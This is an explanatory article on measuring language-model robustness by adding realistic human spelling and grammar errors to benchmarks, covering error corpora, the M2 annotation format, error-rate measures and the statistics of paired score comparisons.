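# Building realistic stress tests for language models from human error distributions

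## What a stress test built from human errors is

A stress test built from human errors measures how well a language model answers questions that contain the mistakes people actually make in writing. The tester copies a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) and adds misspellings, keyboard slips and grammatical mistakes to the copy, about as often and in about the same proportions as some group of writers makes them. The model then answers both sets, and the tester compares the scores. Most benchmarks contain only tidy text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, argue that scores on tidy text often overstate how well a model will do in practice, because people make errors when they type their questions.

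Take a short arithmetic question, invented for the purpose:

> A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many does she sell in all?

A hurried typist might produce this:

> A baker sells 12 loaves in the mornign and twice as many in the afternon. How many does she sell in all?

And here is a version with a single wrong letter:

> A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twicw as many in the afternoon. How many does she sell in all?

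Suppose that a program found this last version by trying one-letter changes against a particular model until the model stopped answering 36.

The clean question shows whether the model can do the sum when the text has no errors. One question with a typist's errors shows very little, but a thousand of them give an estimate of how many right answers the model would lose with a writer of that kind. The searched version shows that changing one letter can turn a right answer into a wrong one. That matters, particularly if somebody might go looking for the failure, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would run into it. The question has 80 letters, so there are 2,000 ways to replace one letter with another. If the model fails on just one of them, a thorough search will find it every time, while a typist who makes one such replacement at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting it. A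 typist could easily write "twicw", since w and e are neighbours on the keyboard, but the tester chose it by searching for an error that makes the model fail.

### The terms

A *perturbation* is any change a tester makes to a test item, from dropping a comma to rewording the whole question, to see whether the model's answer changes. The *robustness gap* is the model's score on clean text minus its score on the same items with errors in them.

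*Natural errors* are mistakes people made while writing, which researchers have collected with corrections or clean versions. They include typos, where the writer knows the spelling but mistypes it, and learner errors, which come from incomplete knowledge of the language. *Generated errors* are errors a program inserts into clean text, whether or not they imitate human ones. An *adversarial perturbation* is a change that someone selects because it makes a model fail, usually after a search against that model.

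These labels record where an error came from, and the same string can carry any of them. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) note in their survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, that a person could plausibly have typed any misspelling a program produces. Besides natural and synthetic misspellings, they include a "hybrid" category for the common case where a program takes real misspellings from a list and inserts them into sentences whose authors never made them. Under the definitions used here, these are generated errors because, although each misspelling is authentic, the program determines its position in the text and how many others surround it.

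### Why a few wrong letters change the input

People easily read past a typo such as "mornign", but it is harder for a language model to process because the model receives numbers instead of letters. A program called a tokeniser first splits the text into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives the number for each token. Common words often have their own token, while the tokeniser usually has to build rare or misspelled words from fragments.

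*Doctor*, for instance, may be a single token. If its last two letters are swapped, the tokeniser has no entry for *doctro* and might split it into *doct* and *ro* (the exact pieces depend on the vocabulary), so the model receives two less familiar tokens instead of one familiar one. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers that includes this typo, found that such errors tend to do more harm when the tokeniser keeps whole words as tokens. Tokenisers that use smaller pieces split the correct and misspelled words more consistently.

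This fragmentation probably doesn't account for all the damage. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested the effect of segmentation separately from spelling. A tokeniser normally returns one standard segmentation of a string, but others are possible. For example, *probable* can be one token or *prob* plus *able*. They gave models non-standard segmentations without changing any letters. On programming and school mathematics benchmarks, the models usually still recognised the task, though their outputs varied. Jain and colleagues also measured how far non-standard segmentations and typos each moved a 7-billion-parameter model's internal state. For both, the average shift settled down during training in every layer they plotted except the last, where it grew.

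So models learn to handle much of the unusual token splitting. A typo that causes such a split also removes or changes letters that the model would need to recover the word. Some errors cause no unusual split, such as typing "form" for "from", which produces another common word that a tokeniser handles normally and changes only the meaning.

### The procedure

The whole method comes down to five steps.

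1. Choose a group of writers. "People" is too broad, because errors depend on who is writing, in which language and on what device. English typos mostly swap, add or drop visible letters. In Korean, letters combine into syllable blocks, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a slip inside a block either yields a different valid syllable or leaves a stray letter standing alone. Japanese typists often enter Roman letters that software converts into Japanese script, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) found that one wrong Roman letter can come out of the conversion as a corrupted string.

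2. Estimate that group's error profile from an annotated error corpus, meaning a collection of its writing in which somebody has marked and corrected each error. The profile has two parts: the error rate (errors per token, word or character, with the unit stated) and the error mix (the share of each error type among all errors).

3. Put errors into the clean items at that rate and in that mix, and leave protected spans alone. If "12 loaves" becomes "13 loaves", the right answer changes and the item no longer tests what it did. Zhao and colleagues kept errors out of numbers for this reason, whether in digits or in words, and admitted that this makes the text slightly less realistic.

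4. Run the model on both versions of every item and compare the results pair by pair.

5. Report the gap together with its uncertainty.

Pairing matters more than it may seem to. Say a model gets 800 of 1,000 clean items right and 770 of the same items with errors. The gap is 3 percentage points. But the model may have lost 30 answers and gained none, or it may have lost 80 and gained 50 that it had previously got wrong. Write *L* for the losses, *G* for the gains and *n* for the number of items. The gap is (*L* − *G*)/*n*, and its standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate would wander from sample to sample, is

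√(*L* + *G* − (*L* − *G*)²/*n*) / *n*.

The standard error is about 0.5 points with 30 losses and no gains, and about 1.1 points with 80 losses and 50 gains. A tester who treated the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions would get about 1.8 points, and could not tell the 3-point gap from chance with much confidence.

That formula covers only the variation from which questions are in the benchmark. The score also depends on where the errors happen to land, since a typo in "afternoon" may do nothing while one in "twice" may ruin the answer. Testers can account for this by generating the errors several times, with different random choices, and reporting how much the score changes.

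### Where the method comes from

Most of these techniques are more than twenty years old. In *Automatic Evaluation of Robustness and Degradation in Tagging and Parsing* (2003), Bigert, Knutsson and Sjöbergh tested how well Swedish language software handled badly written text. The software included taggers, which label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and a parser, which groups words into phrases. Comparing scores across genres would not have shown whether a lower score came from the errors or from sports reports being harder to parse than economic news. Collecting text with real errors was also difficult, because little of it came with correct analyses and one often cannot tell what the writer meant.

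They instead started from correct text and used a program to misspell 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20% of the words. Every word was equally likely to get an error, and neighbouring keys were more likely to replace each other than distant ones. They made ten versions at each level. *AutoEval and Missplel*, by Bigert, Ericson and Solis, describes the program and explains that such repetition helps because averaging over many versions evens out chance, and that a low standard deviation means the average can be trusted.

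The best tagger's accuracy fell from 95.5% on clean text to 83.3% with a fifth of the words misspelled, a robustness gap of about 12 points. A crude baseline that gave every unknown word the same label fell from 85.2% to 69.0%, so it got almost every misspelled word wrong. The better taggers probably lost less accuracy because they guess an unknown word's class largely from its ending, which a typo often leaves unchanged. The standard deviations were small, averaging 0.13 in the tagging test, but they reflect only the placement of the errors. Bigert and colleagues warned that 15,000 words of text might be too few for firm conclusions.

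The stress test included only misspellings that produce non-words, because a slip that makes another real word can change the correct analysis. This kept the scoring straightforward but made the test somewhat less realistic, because it excluded all errors like "form" for "from".

Two years later, in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Parser Robustness*, Bigert, Sjöbergh and colleagues estimated how much misspellings reduce parser accuracy without using an answer key. They ran five parsers and a tagger on 100,000 words of clean text and on misspelled copies, then counted the words whose output changed. A change can be a loss (right before, wrong now), a gain (the reverse), or a switch from one wrong answer to another. The drop in accuracy is losses minus gains, so it can never exceed the total number of changes. Dividing the share of words that changed by the parser's known accuracy on clean text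 therefore gives an upper bound on the relative drop. Half of that is a lower bound, provided that losses at least equal the switches plus three times the gains. Bigert and colleagues took the midpoint as their estimate. With 20% of words misspelled, it ranged from a 14% relative drop for the most robust parser to 29% for the least robust, although they noted that a parser with more detailed output has more ways to go wrong.

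Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural systems that translated French, German and Czech into English. Their synthetic noise included swapped letters, scrambled words and neighbouring-key typos. For natural noise, they collected real misspellings and other single-word errors from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays, then replaced every word for which they had a recorded error. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale of 0 to 100. On French, one system's score fell from 42.5 on clean text to 17.4 with natural noise and 8.3 with keyboard typos. Results for German and Czech were similar.

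This established that both kinds of noise seriously harm such systems, but we can learn little from it about how much harm the errors in ordinary writing do. The table had entries for between 40% and 51% of the words in the test texts, far more than people get wrong, and the keyboard condition changed a letter in every word. Because the error rates were so different, the gap between 17.4 and 8.3 doesn't show that a keyboard slip is worse than a natural error.

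A German system trained on keyboard typos scored 33.3 on keyboard typos but only 13.9 on natural noise, about the same as without that training. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the natural German errors by hand and found two common kinds that their synthetic noise did not imitate: about a third followed the sound of the word (*Trozdem* for *Trotzdem*), and another third left letters out.

Later work softened this somewhat. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reported that training on a broader mixture of artificial errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to natural errors. The same training made no significant difference on MTNT, a collection of naturally noisy text from Reddit. Artificial errors can evidently substitute for some human ones, but how well they do so depends on the kinds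 of artificial errors used and the people whose errors they are meant to represent.

By this point researchers had tested models with errors in 1%, 20%, half and all of the words, but none of these rates came from counting people's errors. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier tests had set the amount and type of noise arbitrarily. They proposed estimating both from annotated error corpora, separately for each group of writers, and built an error generator called KaziText to do so. In their corpora, the share of tokens with errors ranged from 4.7% for native English students to 22.1% for second-language learners of Czech. An error rate of 20% is therefore roughly right for the Czech learners but about four times too high for the English students, even if the errors are of the right kind.

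Náplava and colleagues worked with the translation and text-analysis systems of their day. Sperduti and Moreo report in the 2026 version of their survey that the field has since shifted from building error-resistant systems to checking how well large language models handle errors, partly because retraining these models is expensive. They add that some models, especially commercial ones, are already highly resistant to misspellings. Where that holds, the gaps are small, and a tester who picks the wrong error rate or skips the pairing can easily miss them or report gaps that don't exist.

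## Kinds of human error and the corpora that record them

To estimate an error profile, someone must first decide which departures from standard spelling and grammar count as errors and which errors belong together. Neither decision is easy, and the people who compiled the main corpora made them differently, which matters a good deal to a tester who wants to use their figures.

### Slips, gaps in knowledge and deliberate spellings

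Typos and learner errors differ in their cause, but a corpus usually preserves only the text.

Sometimes the cause of an error is obvious. *RILEC* (2026), a dataset of English errors typical of Russian speakers, includes a student who wrote "cassa" for "cashier", which is a Russian word in Latin letters. The cause of another error in the dataset, "$5 billions", is less clear. *RILEC* attributes the extra *s* to Russian, which needs a plural there, and for a Russian student this is probably right. From an unknown writer on a web forum, the same *s* could just as well be a stray keystroke. Knowing the writer's first language, or whether they write "5 billion" elsewhere, would help distinguish the two causes.

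Other departures may not be errors at all. "Labour" is correct in Britain but non-standard in the United States, so an annotator has to know which standard the writer was following. If an essay contains both "labour" and "color", one of them is presumably an error, but it is unclear which.

Informal writing causes similar problems. People stretch words for emphasis, as in "wooooow", which nobody would call a typo. But "soo good" might be emphasis or an accidental double key press.

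Missing diacritics, the marks on letters such as *č* and *ř*, may or may not count as errors in Czech. Náplava and colleagues point out that users may leave them out on purpose, and that this is common in informal web text. A missing mark is probably a slip if the message has the other nineteen, and probably a habit if the message has none. If half are missing, it is hard to tell. KaziText, their error generator, can strip the marks from single letters or from a whole sentence, and they built a separate profile for web discussions without any diacritics. It seems right to keep such a profile separate, because a model that handles unmarked Czech badly has a different problem from one that handles typos badly. Testers may well want to include the profile, since real users do write this way.

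### Three ways to sort errors

The simplest scheme classifies errors by what happened at the keyboard. A typist can replace a letter ("twicw"), insert one, leave one out, or transpose two neighbours ("mornign"). In *Correcting the Autocorrect*, Shah and de Melo (2020) counted these operations in 39,171 pairs of mistyped and correct words from Twitter. Replacements, insertions and omissions made up most of the errors, and transpositions were fairly rare. They counted doubled letters separately, because in "lletter" nobody can tell which *l* is extra.

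They then turned the counts into probabilities for each letter. For replacements of a letter *c*, the two quantities are

P(replacement | *c*) = (times *c* was replaced) / (times *c* occurs)

P(*c′* | *c*) = (times *c′* replaced *c*) / (times anything replaced *c*).

It is important to divide the number of times typists leave out a letter by how often that letter occurs. Typists leave out *e* a lot, but because *e* is so common, the raw count doesn't show that it is especially easy to miss.

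This scheme suits typos. It can also describe learner errors, but not very usefully, because it treats a missing "the" as four typing errors (three omitted letters and an omitted space) rather than one missing word.

KaziText covers more than single-letter errors. Its eight error classes are diacritics, capitals, spelling, prefixes and suffixes, punctuation, spacing, word order, and "common other", which is for substitutions that are frequent in the corpus, such as "a" for "the". Náplava and colleagues avoided hand-written rules for particular languages, so the same classes work for English, Czech, German and Russian.

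The classes overlap. The capitalisation error in "london" is also a spelling error, and "common other" can cover almost anything. Náplava and colleagues therefore added the classes one at a time in a fixed order, from diacritics to "common other", and measured performance after each addition instead of testing each class on its own. The drop after adding spelling errors is their effect on text that already has errors in diacritics and capitals, and it might differ if the classes were added in another order.

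ERRANT (ERRor ANnotation Toolkit) sorts errors mainly by grammar. *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and Briscoe, 2017) describes how it compares a sentence with its correction, finds the words that changed, and gives each change one of 25 types. Most of the types are parts of speech, such as nouns, prepositions and determiners (words like "the", "a" and "this"). The rest cover errors that parts of speech don't capture well, such as those in spelling and word order. A prefix shows whether a word was missing (M), replaced (R) or unnecessary (U), so M:DET means a missing determiner.

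ERRANT assigns error types using about 50 rules, whose order decides the borderline cases. Suppose the correct word is "is". If the writer put "IS", only the capitalization differs, so it is an orthography error. "Iss" isn't in the dictionary, so it is a spelling error. "Has" is a different verb, so it is a verb error. Three other errors use the right verb: "being" is an error of form, "was" of tense and "are" of agreement with the subject.

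Because of this order, ERRANT never classifies a misspelling that produces another real word, such as "form" for "from", as a spelling error, so its "spelling errors" are mostly non-words. Its dictionary is also British, and Bryant and colleagues list "color" corrected to "colour" as an example of a spelling error, although ERRANT would label it only if an annotator had made that correction.

Five researchers checked 200 of the labels and, on average, rated 86.3% good, 10.0% acceptable and 3.7% bad. This is reassuring, but the raters were shown each label, and accepting a label is easier than coming up with it independently. Many of the bad labels arose because ERRANT had misidentified a word's part of speech. For instance, when "ring" was corrected to "rings", it might label the word a noun when it was a verb.

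ERRANT itself handles only English. Researchers have adapted it for German, Greek, Arabic and Czech, according to the survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022).

### One sentence in an M2 file

Compilers usually distribute annotated error corpora in a plain-text format called M2. Here is an invented sentence from a learner who also mistypes a word:

> She sell twelve laoves in morning.

An annotator corrects it to "She sells twelve loaves in the morning." In M2, the sentence and its three corrections look like this:

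```
S She sell twelve laoves in morning .
A 1 2|||R:VERB:SVA|||sells|||REQUIRED|||-NONE-|||0
A 3 4|||R:SPELL|||loaves|||REQUIRED|||-NONE-|||0
A 5 5|||M:DET|||the|||REQUIRED|||-NONE-|||0
```

The line that begins with S holds the original sentence, split into tokens (here, words and punctuation marks). Each line that begins with A holds one edit. The two numbers give the edit's position, counting from zero, so "1 2" covers the token between positions 1 and 2, which is "sell". The rest of the line contains the error type, the correction, two fields that hardly anyone uses, and the annotator's number.

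"Sell" is a real word and a form of the right verb. Neither "sell" nor "sells" is a participle or a past tense, and "sells" is the third-person present, so the rules classify the error as subject-verb agreement (SVA). "Laoves" isn't a word, so it counts as a spelling error. The missing "the" has no token of its own, so its edit starts and ends at the same position, 5, just before "morning".

A second annotator might have preferred "each morning" and replaced "in" with "each", which changes a preposition into a determiner. ERRANT has no settled way to classify such edits. *SERRANT* (Oren and Abend, 2021) explains that ERRANT may choose the error type from the original word or from the correction, and quite often falls back on the type OTHER.

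M2 can store several annotators' versions of one sentence. The University of Cambridge's *Building Educational Applications 2019 Shared Task* page gives the example "This are a sentence". One annotator corrects "are" and adds "good" before "sentence", another corrects only "are", and a third changes nothing, which the file records as a "noop". The organisers warn against applying all the annotators' edits at once, since they can interfere with each other. Counting errors requires similar care, because adding up all the lines would count the single wrong "are" twice.

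Two annotators who agree on the corrected sentence can still record different numbers of errors. If one changes "have eating" to "has eaten" in a single edit and the other corrects each word separately, the first records one error and the second records two.

### Where the records come from

Much of the data on English learner errors comes from three collections of student writing. FCE contains 1,244 answers to questions from the First Certificate in English exam. NUCLE contains about 1,400 essays from National University of Singapore courses for undergraduates who needed help with academic English (Dahlmeier, Ng and Wu, 2013, *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of Learner English*). The third collection comes from Write & Improve, a website that gives learners automated feedback on their writing. Bryant, Felice and colleagues (2019) published 3,600 texts from the site in *The BEA-2019 Shared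 Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, together with 100 essays by British and American students from an older collection called LOCNESS.

These corpora have detailed corrections, but they contain essays, letters and stories, which are not what people usually type into a chatbot. The Write & Improve corpus also excludes technical essays and anything under 33 words, so the baker question from the previous section, at 22 words, would have been too short. The sample of native writing is also small, at 100 essays.

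Other corpora come from edit histories. WikiTypos draws on Wikipedia, and the GitHub Typo Corpus draws on GitHub, a site where programmers store successive versions of their code and documentation. When somebody changes "recieve" to "receive", the history keeps both versions, so researchers get an error and its correction without paying an annotator. They still have to separate corrections from the many edits that reword a sentence or add a fact.

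These histories leave out errors that nobody fixed and errors that writers fixed before saving. They are therefore a poor guide to the error rate, and even their mix of errors probably leans towards mistakes that readers notice easily. The Twitter word pairs that Shah and de Melo used are narrower still, with only lower-case letters and no sentences, so they hold no information about capitals, punctuation or grammar.

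Keystroke logs, which Baba and Suzuki used in a 2012 study of spelling errors, record the keys a person presses, including the backspace, so they capture errors that the writer corrected immediately and that don't appear in the finished text. The logs are excellent for studying typing slips, but a stress test should leave out most of these corrected errors because the model normally receives the message after the writer has fixed them. The same caution applies to an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues (2021), described by Sperduti and Moreo, in which participants retyped questions without being able to correct their mistakes. Those errors are natural, but the participants presumably left more of them than they would have in an ordinary message.

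### Why the error mixes differ

FCE and NUCLE originally had incompatible sets of error types, and the Write & Improve texts had none. For their 2019 report, Bryant and colleagues made the three corpora comparable by keeping the human corrections and labeling them all with ERRANT. The table gives the main types as percentages of all edits. Its "Verb" row combines errors of tense, form, agreement and inflection.

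| Error type | FCE | NUCLE | Write & Improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 10.86 | 15.98 | 11.25 |
| Preposition | 11.21 | 7.69 | 9.79 |
| Verb | 11.30 | 13.98 | 11.90 |
| Noun number | 3.34 | 8.13 | 4.05 |
| Punctuation | 9.71 | 5.16 | 17.16 |
| Spelling | 9.59 | 0.26 | 3.74 |
| Capitals and spacing | 2.94 | 1.62 | 4.77 |
| Word order | 1.82 | 0.66 | 1.64 |
| OTHER | 13.26 | 25.65 | 12.76 |
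| All remaining types | 25.97 | 20.87 | 22.94 |

The last column describes learners only. Researchers often cite it as "W&I+LOCNESS", but it comes from the training part of that corpus, which has no LOCNESS essays.

The shares for determiners and verbs are fairly similar across the corpora, but spelling ranges from nearly a tenth of all edits to almost none. Bryant and colleagues discuss several differences between the corpora but don't explain this one. NUCLE's original tags, which grouped spelling, typos, punctuation and capitals under "mechanics", can't be the direct cause, because ERRANT labelled the corrections without using those tags.

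The most likely explanation is that the students in Singapore used a spellchecker. They wrote their essays as course assignments, and one assignment told them to cite very recent publications, which would be hard to do in an exam room. NUCLE's share works out to about 116 spelling errors in 1.16 million tokens, or one in 10,000, compared with about one in 105 in FCE. Someone writing in a second language without help is very unlikely to misspell only one word in 10,000. Dahlmeier and colleagues' example for the mechanics tag, "affect" for "effect", also hints at a spellchecker, because a basic one would miss that error. ERRANT wouldn't count it as spelling either.

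Write & Improve falls in between, with about one spelling error in 264 tokens. Its users got automated feedback and could revise their texts, and the corpus keeps only the final versions. Its large share of punctuation errors also lowers the share of every other error type, but this has little effect on the comparison with FCE. Without punctuation errors, spelling would be 4.5% of edits in Write & Improve and 10.6% in FCE.

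This doesn't prove that spellcheckers are responsible, since the instructors in Singapore may have overlooked some misspellings. Whatever the cause, a tester who puts 1,000 errors into a benchmark would include about 96 misspellings with FCE's mix, 37 with Write & Improve's and 3 with NUCLE's. The tester would learn almost nothing from NUCLE's mix about how a model handles misspelled words, even though the errors came from a million words of real student writing. Testers therefore need to match the writing conditions as well as the writers, including whether people had a spellchecker, how much time they had and whether they could revise. None of the three corpora closely matches typing on a phone, where, as Shah and de Melo note, autocorrect can introduce errors of its own.

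The people who mark the errors may also affect the mix. Noun number errors are about twice as common in NUCLE as in the other two corpora. Bryant and colleagues suggest this may be because a 2013 competition based on NUCLE targeted noun number, among other types. But the instructors finished annotating NUCLE in April 2010, so this explanation would work only if somebody revised the corrections for the competition. Perhaps these students just made more noun number errors.

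### The mix inside each type

If 11.25% of the errors in a test should involve determiners, the designer still has to decide which kinds of determiner error to include. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), which uses error-type shares to build test items, breaks determiner errors down further using the Write & Improve training data. Writers left the determiner out in 43.1% of these errors, chose the wrong one in 19.5%, and added one that didn't belong in 37.4%. A program that only deletes articles would therefore imitate fewer than half of them. Unnecessary determiners alone make up about 4.2% of all edits in that data, more than misspellings do.

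Preposition errors follow a different pattern. Writers chose the wrong preposition in 64.9% of these errors, left one out in 20.1% and added an unnecessary one in 15.0%. This makes sense because English usually needs some preposition where learners put one, and they have difficulty knowing which to use.

These inner distributions also vary between corpora. Tense errors make up about half of the verb errors in each corpus, but agreement errors such as "she sell" make up 13% in FCE, 19% in Write & Improve and 25% in NUCLE. A tester who took the overall mix from one corpus and the inner distribution from another would get a profile that fits neither group of writers.

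### Unclear types and disagreeing annotators

OTHER is among the largest types in all three corpora. Bryant and colleagues think it is so large in NUCLE because the edits there are longer and messier, so they don't fit a more specific type. *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models* (2023) cites an earlier check of 100 FCE sentence pairs labelled OTHER, which found that up to 39% could have had a more precise label. *Classifying Syntactic Errors in Learner Language* (2020) classifies errors by the part of speech before and after correction, and found a class for about 60% of the errors ERRANT had put in OTHER.

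Dropping OTHER and rescaling the remaining shares to 100% assumes that the errors in OTHER have the same mix of types as the rest. That is doubtful, because long rewrites are more likely to end up in OTHER. In NUCLE, the assumption would apply to a quarter of the errors.

Annotators also disagree about what an error is. Before annotating NUCLE, Dahlmeier and colleagues had three instructors mark 96 usable essays, two to each essay. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

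κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average kappa was only 0.39 for whether a word contained an error. When both instructors had marked a word, kappa was 0.55 for the type of error and 0.48 for the type and correction together.

Suppose that each instructor marks a tenth of the words. By chance alone, they would agree on 82% of words, mostly by leaving the same ones unmarked. With a kappa of 0.39, they would agree on 89%, but each would have marked only about 45% of the words that the other marked. In one sentence from the study, both instructors changed "the real" to use "reality", but only one also deleted "the", so a count of determiner errors would include one from that instructor's corrections and none from the other's.

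The four linguists who checked *RILEC* agreed more closely, with kappas between 0.72 and 0.84. But their task was easier, because they had practised together on 100 sentences and every sentence they judged came from a set in which earlier annotators had already found an error caused by Russian.

Each essay in the main part of NUCLE had only one annotator because the budget didn't cover more. An error profile based on it therefore partly reflects how strict the instructors who annotated it were, and the corpus provides no direct way to measure that effect. The test set of Write & Improve and LOCNESS has five annotations of every text, so a tester with access to them could estimate a separate profile from each annotator's corrections and measure how much the five profiles differ.

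## How often people make errors

There are several ways to calculate an error rate, and they can give very different results for the same text. Take another invented sentence:

> He have eating both laoves in kitchen.

The writer meant "He has eaten both loaves in the kitchen." Correcting the original sentence takes three edits if changing "have eating" to "has eaten" counts as one, and four if it counts as two.

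### The competing measures

*Edits per token* is the number of edits divided by the number of tokens in the text as written. The sentence has eight tokens, including the full stop, so its rate is 3/8 (37.5%) with three edits and 4/8 (50%) with four.

*Token-level edit distance over length* avoids this problem. It is *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens in the clean text and *d* is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one version into the other. Here three tokens need replacing and one is missing, so the rate is 4/9, or 44.4%, however the annotator groups the corrections. Marcuzzi and colleagues use this measure for their test items, but leave protected spans out of *n*.

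*Character edit distance over length* is the same calculation with letters, spaces and punctuation marks instead of tokens. Turning "has" into "have", turning "eaten" into "eating" and swapping the letters in "laoves" each take two changes. The missing "the" counts as four because a space is missing too. That makes 10 changes in 40 characters, or 25%. *READIN* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a Chinese benchmark built from retyped test items, divides by the length of the clean text. Typing researchers usually divide by the length of the longer version, which gives the same result here.

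*Share of words affected* is the number of wrong words divided by the number of words. Three of the seven words in the sentence are wrong, so the share is 42.9%. The missing "the" doesn't count, because the writer never wrote it. Zhao and colleagues instead divide the number of typos by the number of words. "Laoves" is the only typo, so their rate would be 1/8, or 12.5%.

The same sentence can therefore have an error rate from 12.5% to 50%. Even when the only error is "laoves", the rate is 11.1% of tokens but 5% of characters. A tester who took the 5% from a typing study and applied it to tokens would introduce fewer than half as many errors as the writer made.

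### Rates in annotated corpora

Náplava and colleagues give token error rates for ten corpora:

| Writers | Corpus or kind of text | Token error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Native English students | LOCNESS | 4.7% |
| English learners | NUCLE | 6.6% |
| English learners | FCE | 11.5% |
| English learners | Write & Improve | 11.7% |
| Native Czech students | School essays | 5.8% |
| Native Czech speakers | Web discussions | 15.6% |
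| Romani children and teenagers writing Czech | AKCES-GEC | 20.3% |
| Czech learners | AKCES-GEC essays | 22.1% |
| German learners | Falko-MERLIN | 16.8% |
| Russian learners and heritage speakers | RULEC-GEC | 6.4% |

These rates are higher than the number of edits per token. Bryant and colleagues' counts for the three English learner corpora give about 3.8 edits per 100 tokens in NUCLE and about 10 in each of the others. The difference is largest in NUCLE, where edits tend to be longer, so Náplava and colleagues may have counted every token that an edit changes. The details of their calculation are in their published code.

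Náplava and colleagues also give a second set of rates in their text and graphs, and they don't explain why it differs from the table. The rate for Czech learners is 27.1% instead of 22.1%. This is probably not a misprint, because the rate for native Czech students also differs, at 6.4% instead of 5.8%. The graphs treat English learners as one group with a rate of 11.3%, but their three corpora in the table average only about 9.4% when weighted by number of sentences. The researchers estimated separate profiles from the development and test parts of each corpus, so perhaps the graphs show the test parts and the table shows whole corpora. If so, the rate for Czech learners can change by five points depending on which essays are in the sample.

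Marcuzzi and colleagues cite Bryant and colleagues for a typical error rate of 10 to 20% of tokens in learner corpora. FCE and Write & Improve are at the bottom of that range, at 10 to 12% depending on the measure, and NUCLE is well below it. The rates near 20% in the table come from Czech and German. For an English test like theirs, 10% therefore seems a better choice than 15%, and their 20% and 30% conditions represent people who make far more errors than the average learner in the English corpora.

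### Errors made and errors left

Typing researchers know what a participant was supposed to write, so no annotator has to guess the intended text. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, asked 168,960 volunteers to copy 15 English sentences each on computer keyboards, as quickly and accurately as possible. The finished sentences had an average character error rate of 1.17%. Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019), in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, gave the same task to 37,370 people on phones and tablets and found an error rate twice as high, 2.34%. These participants also pressed backspace less often, 1.89 times per sentence versus 2.29 on computers. Palin and colleagues suggest that people leave more errors on a phone because correcting them takes more effort.

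To compare these figures with the corpora, one has to convert characters into words. If errors hit characters independently at rate *c*, a word of *L* letters contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *c*)^*L*.

For five-letter words, this gives at least one error in 5.7% of words typed on computers and 11.2% on phones. The real shares are probably lower, because errors bunch together. Skipping a whole word, for instance, adds several character errors at once.

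People make many more errors than they leave in the text. On computers, 6.31% of key presses were backspace or delete. For 783 of the participants, Dhakal and colleagues also counted the errors that people had fixed, and found 1.65% substitutions, 0.80% omissions and 0.67% insertions, or about 3.1% in total. Only 1.17% were left in the text, which suggests that people corrected well over half of their errors. This comparison is rough, because Dhakal and colleagues chose the 783 participants to represent eight typing styles rather than at random.

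*Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated phone user that makes errors and tries to catch them. It can miss a key, forget to type a letter, or misread a typo as the correct word. Misreading matters most for the finished text, because people don't fix typos they haven't noticed. The paper cites earlier findings that people leave more typos when they feel free to, and that they type faster when they trust autocorrect. This may be why phone users who relied on autocorrect alone had about the same error rate as those with no typing aids (2.4% and 2.3%), but typed 43 words a minute instead of 35.

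Age and health also affect how often people make errors and which kinds they make. Shi and colleagues cite one study in which older people's most common error was leaving out a letter, and another in which people with Parkinson's disease made significantly more insertions, substitutions and omissions.

Only the errors left in the text matter for a stress test, and *READIN* shows how much higher their rate can be when people can't correct them. Si and colleagues had people retype Chinese test items without fixing mistakes, and made them redo any item they typed too slowly. The character error rate was 17% to 19%, depending on the dataset, and 25% to 28% when counting only the worst of three typists for each item.

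The rate is high partly because people type Chinese by entering the sound in Roman letters and picking from a list of words, so one wrong choice can change several characters. The rules also raised the rate, and Si and colleagues chose them to do so because they wanted a wide variety of errors for stress testing.

### How precise is an error rate?

Suppose that 100 students each write an essay of 500 tokens, and that 2,350 of the 50,000 tokens contain an error. The estimated rate *p* is 4.7%. The usual standard error for a proportion based on *N* observations is

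√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*),

or about 0.095 percentage points here. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.5% to 4.9%.

This interval is much too narrow. The formula treats the essays as 50,000 independent observations, but a student who doesn't know when to use "the" will get it wrong throughout. Errors also cluster within sentences, because some sentences are harder to write than others and one wrong choice can lead to another. A second page by the same student therefore adds less information than a page by a different student.

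The *design effect* measures how much information this costs. With *m* tokens per writer, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between writers. Say ρ is 0.02. That sounds negligible, but the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02, or about 11. The 50,000 tokens are worth only about 4,550 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 4.1% and 5.3%.

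One can get nearly the same answer more easily by calculating a separate rate for each student and dividing the standard deviation of the 100 rates by √100. In this example the standard deviation is about 3.1 points, so the standard error is about 0.31 points. If the essays differ in length, one can instead draw 100 whole essays at random from the collection, allowing repeats, recalculate the rate, and do this a few thousand times to see how much the rate varies.

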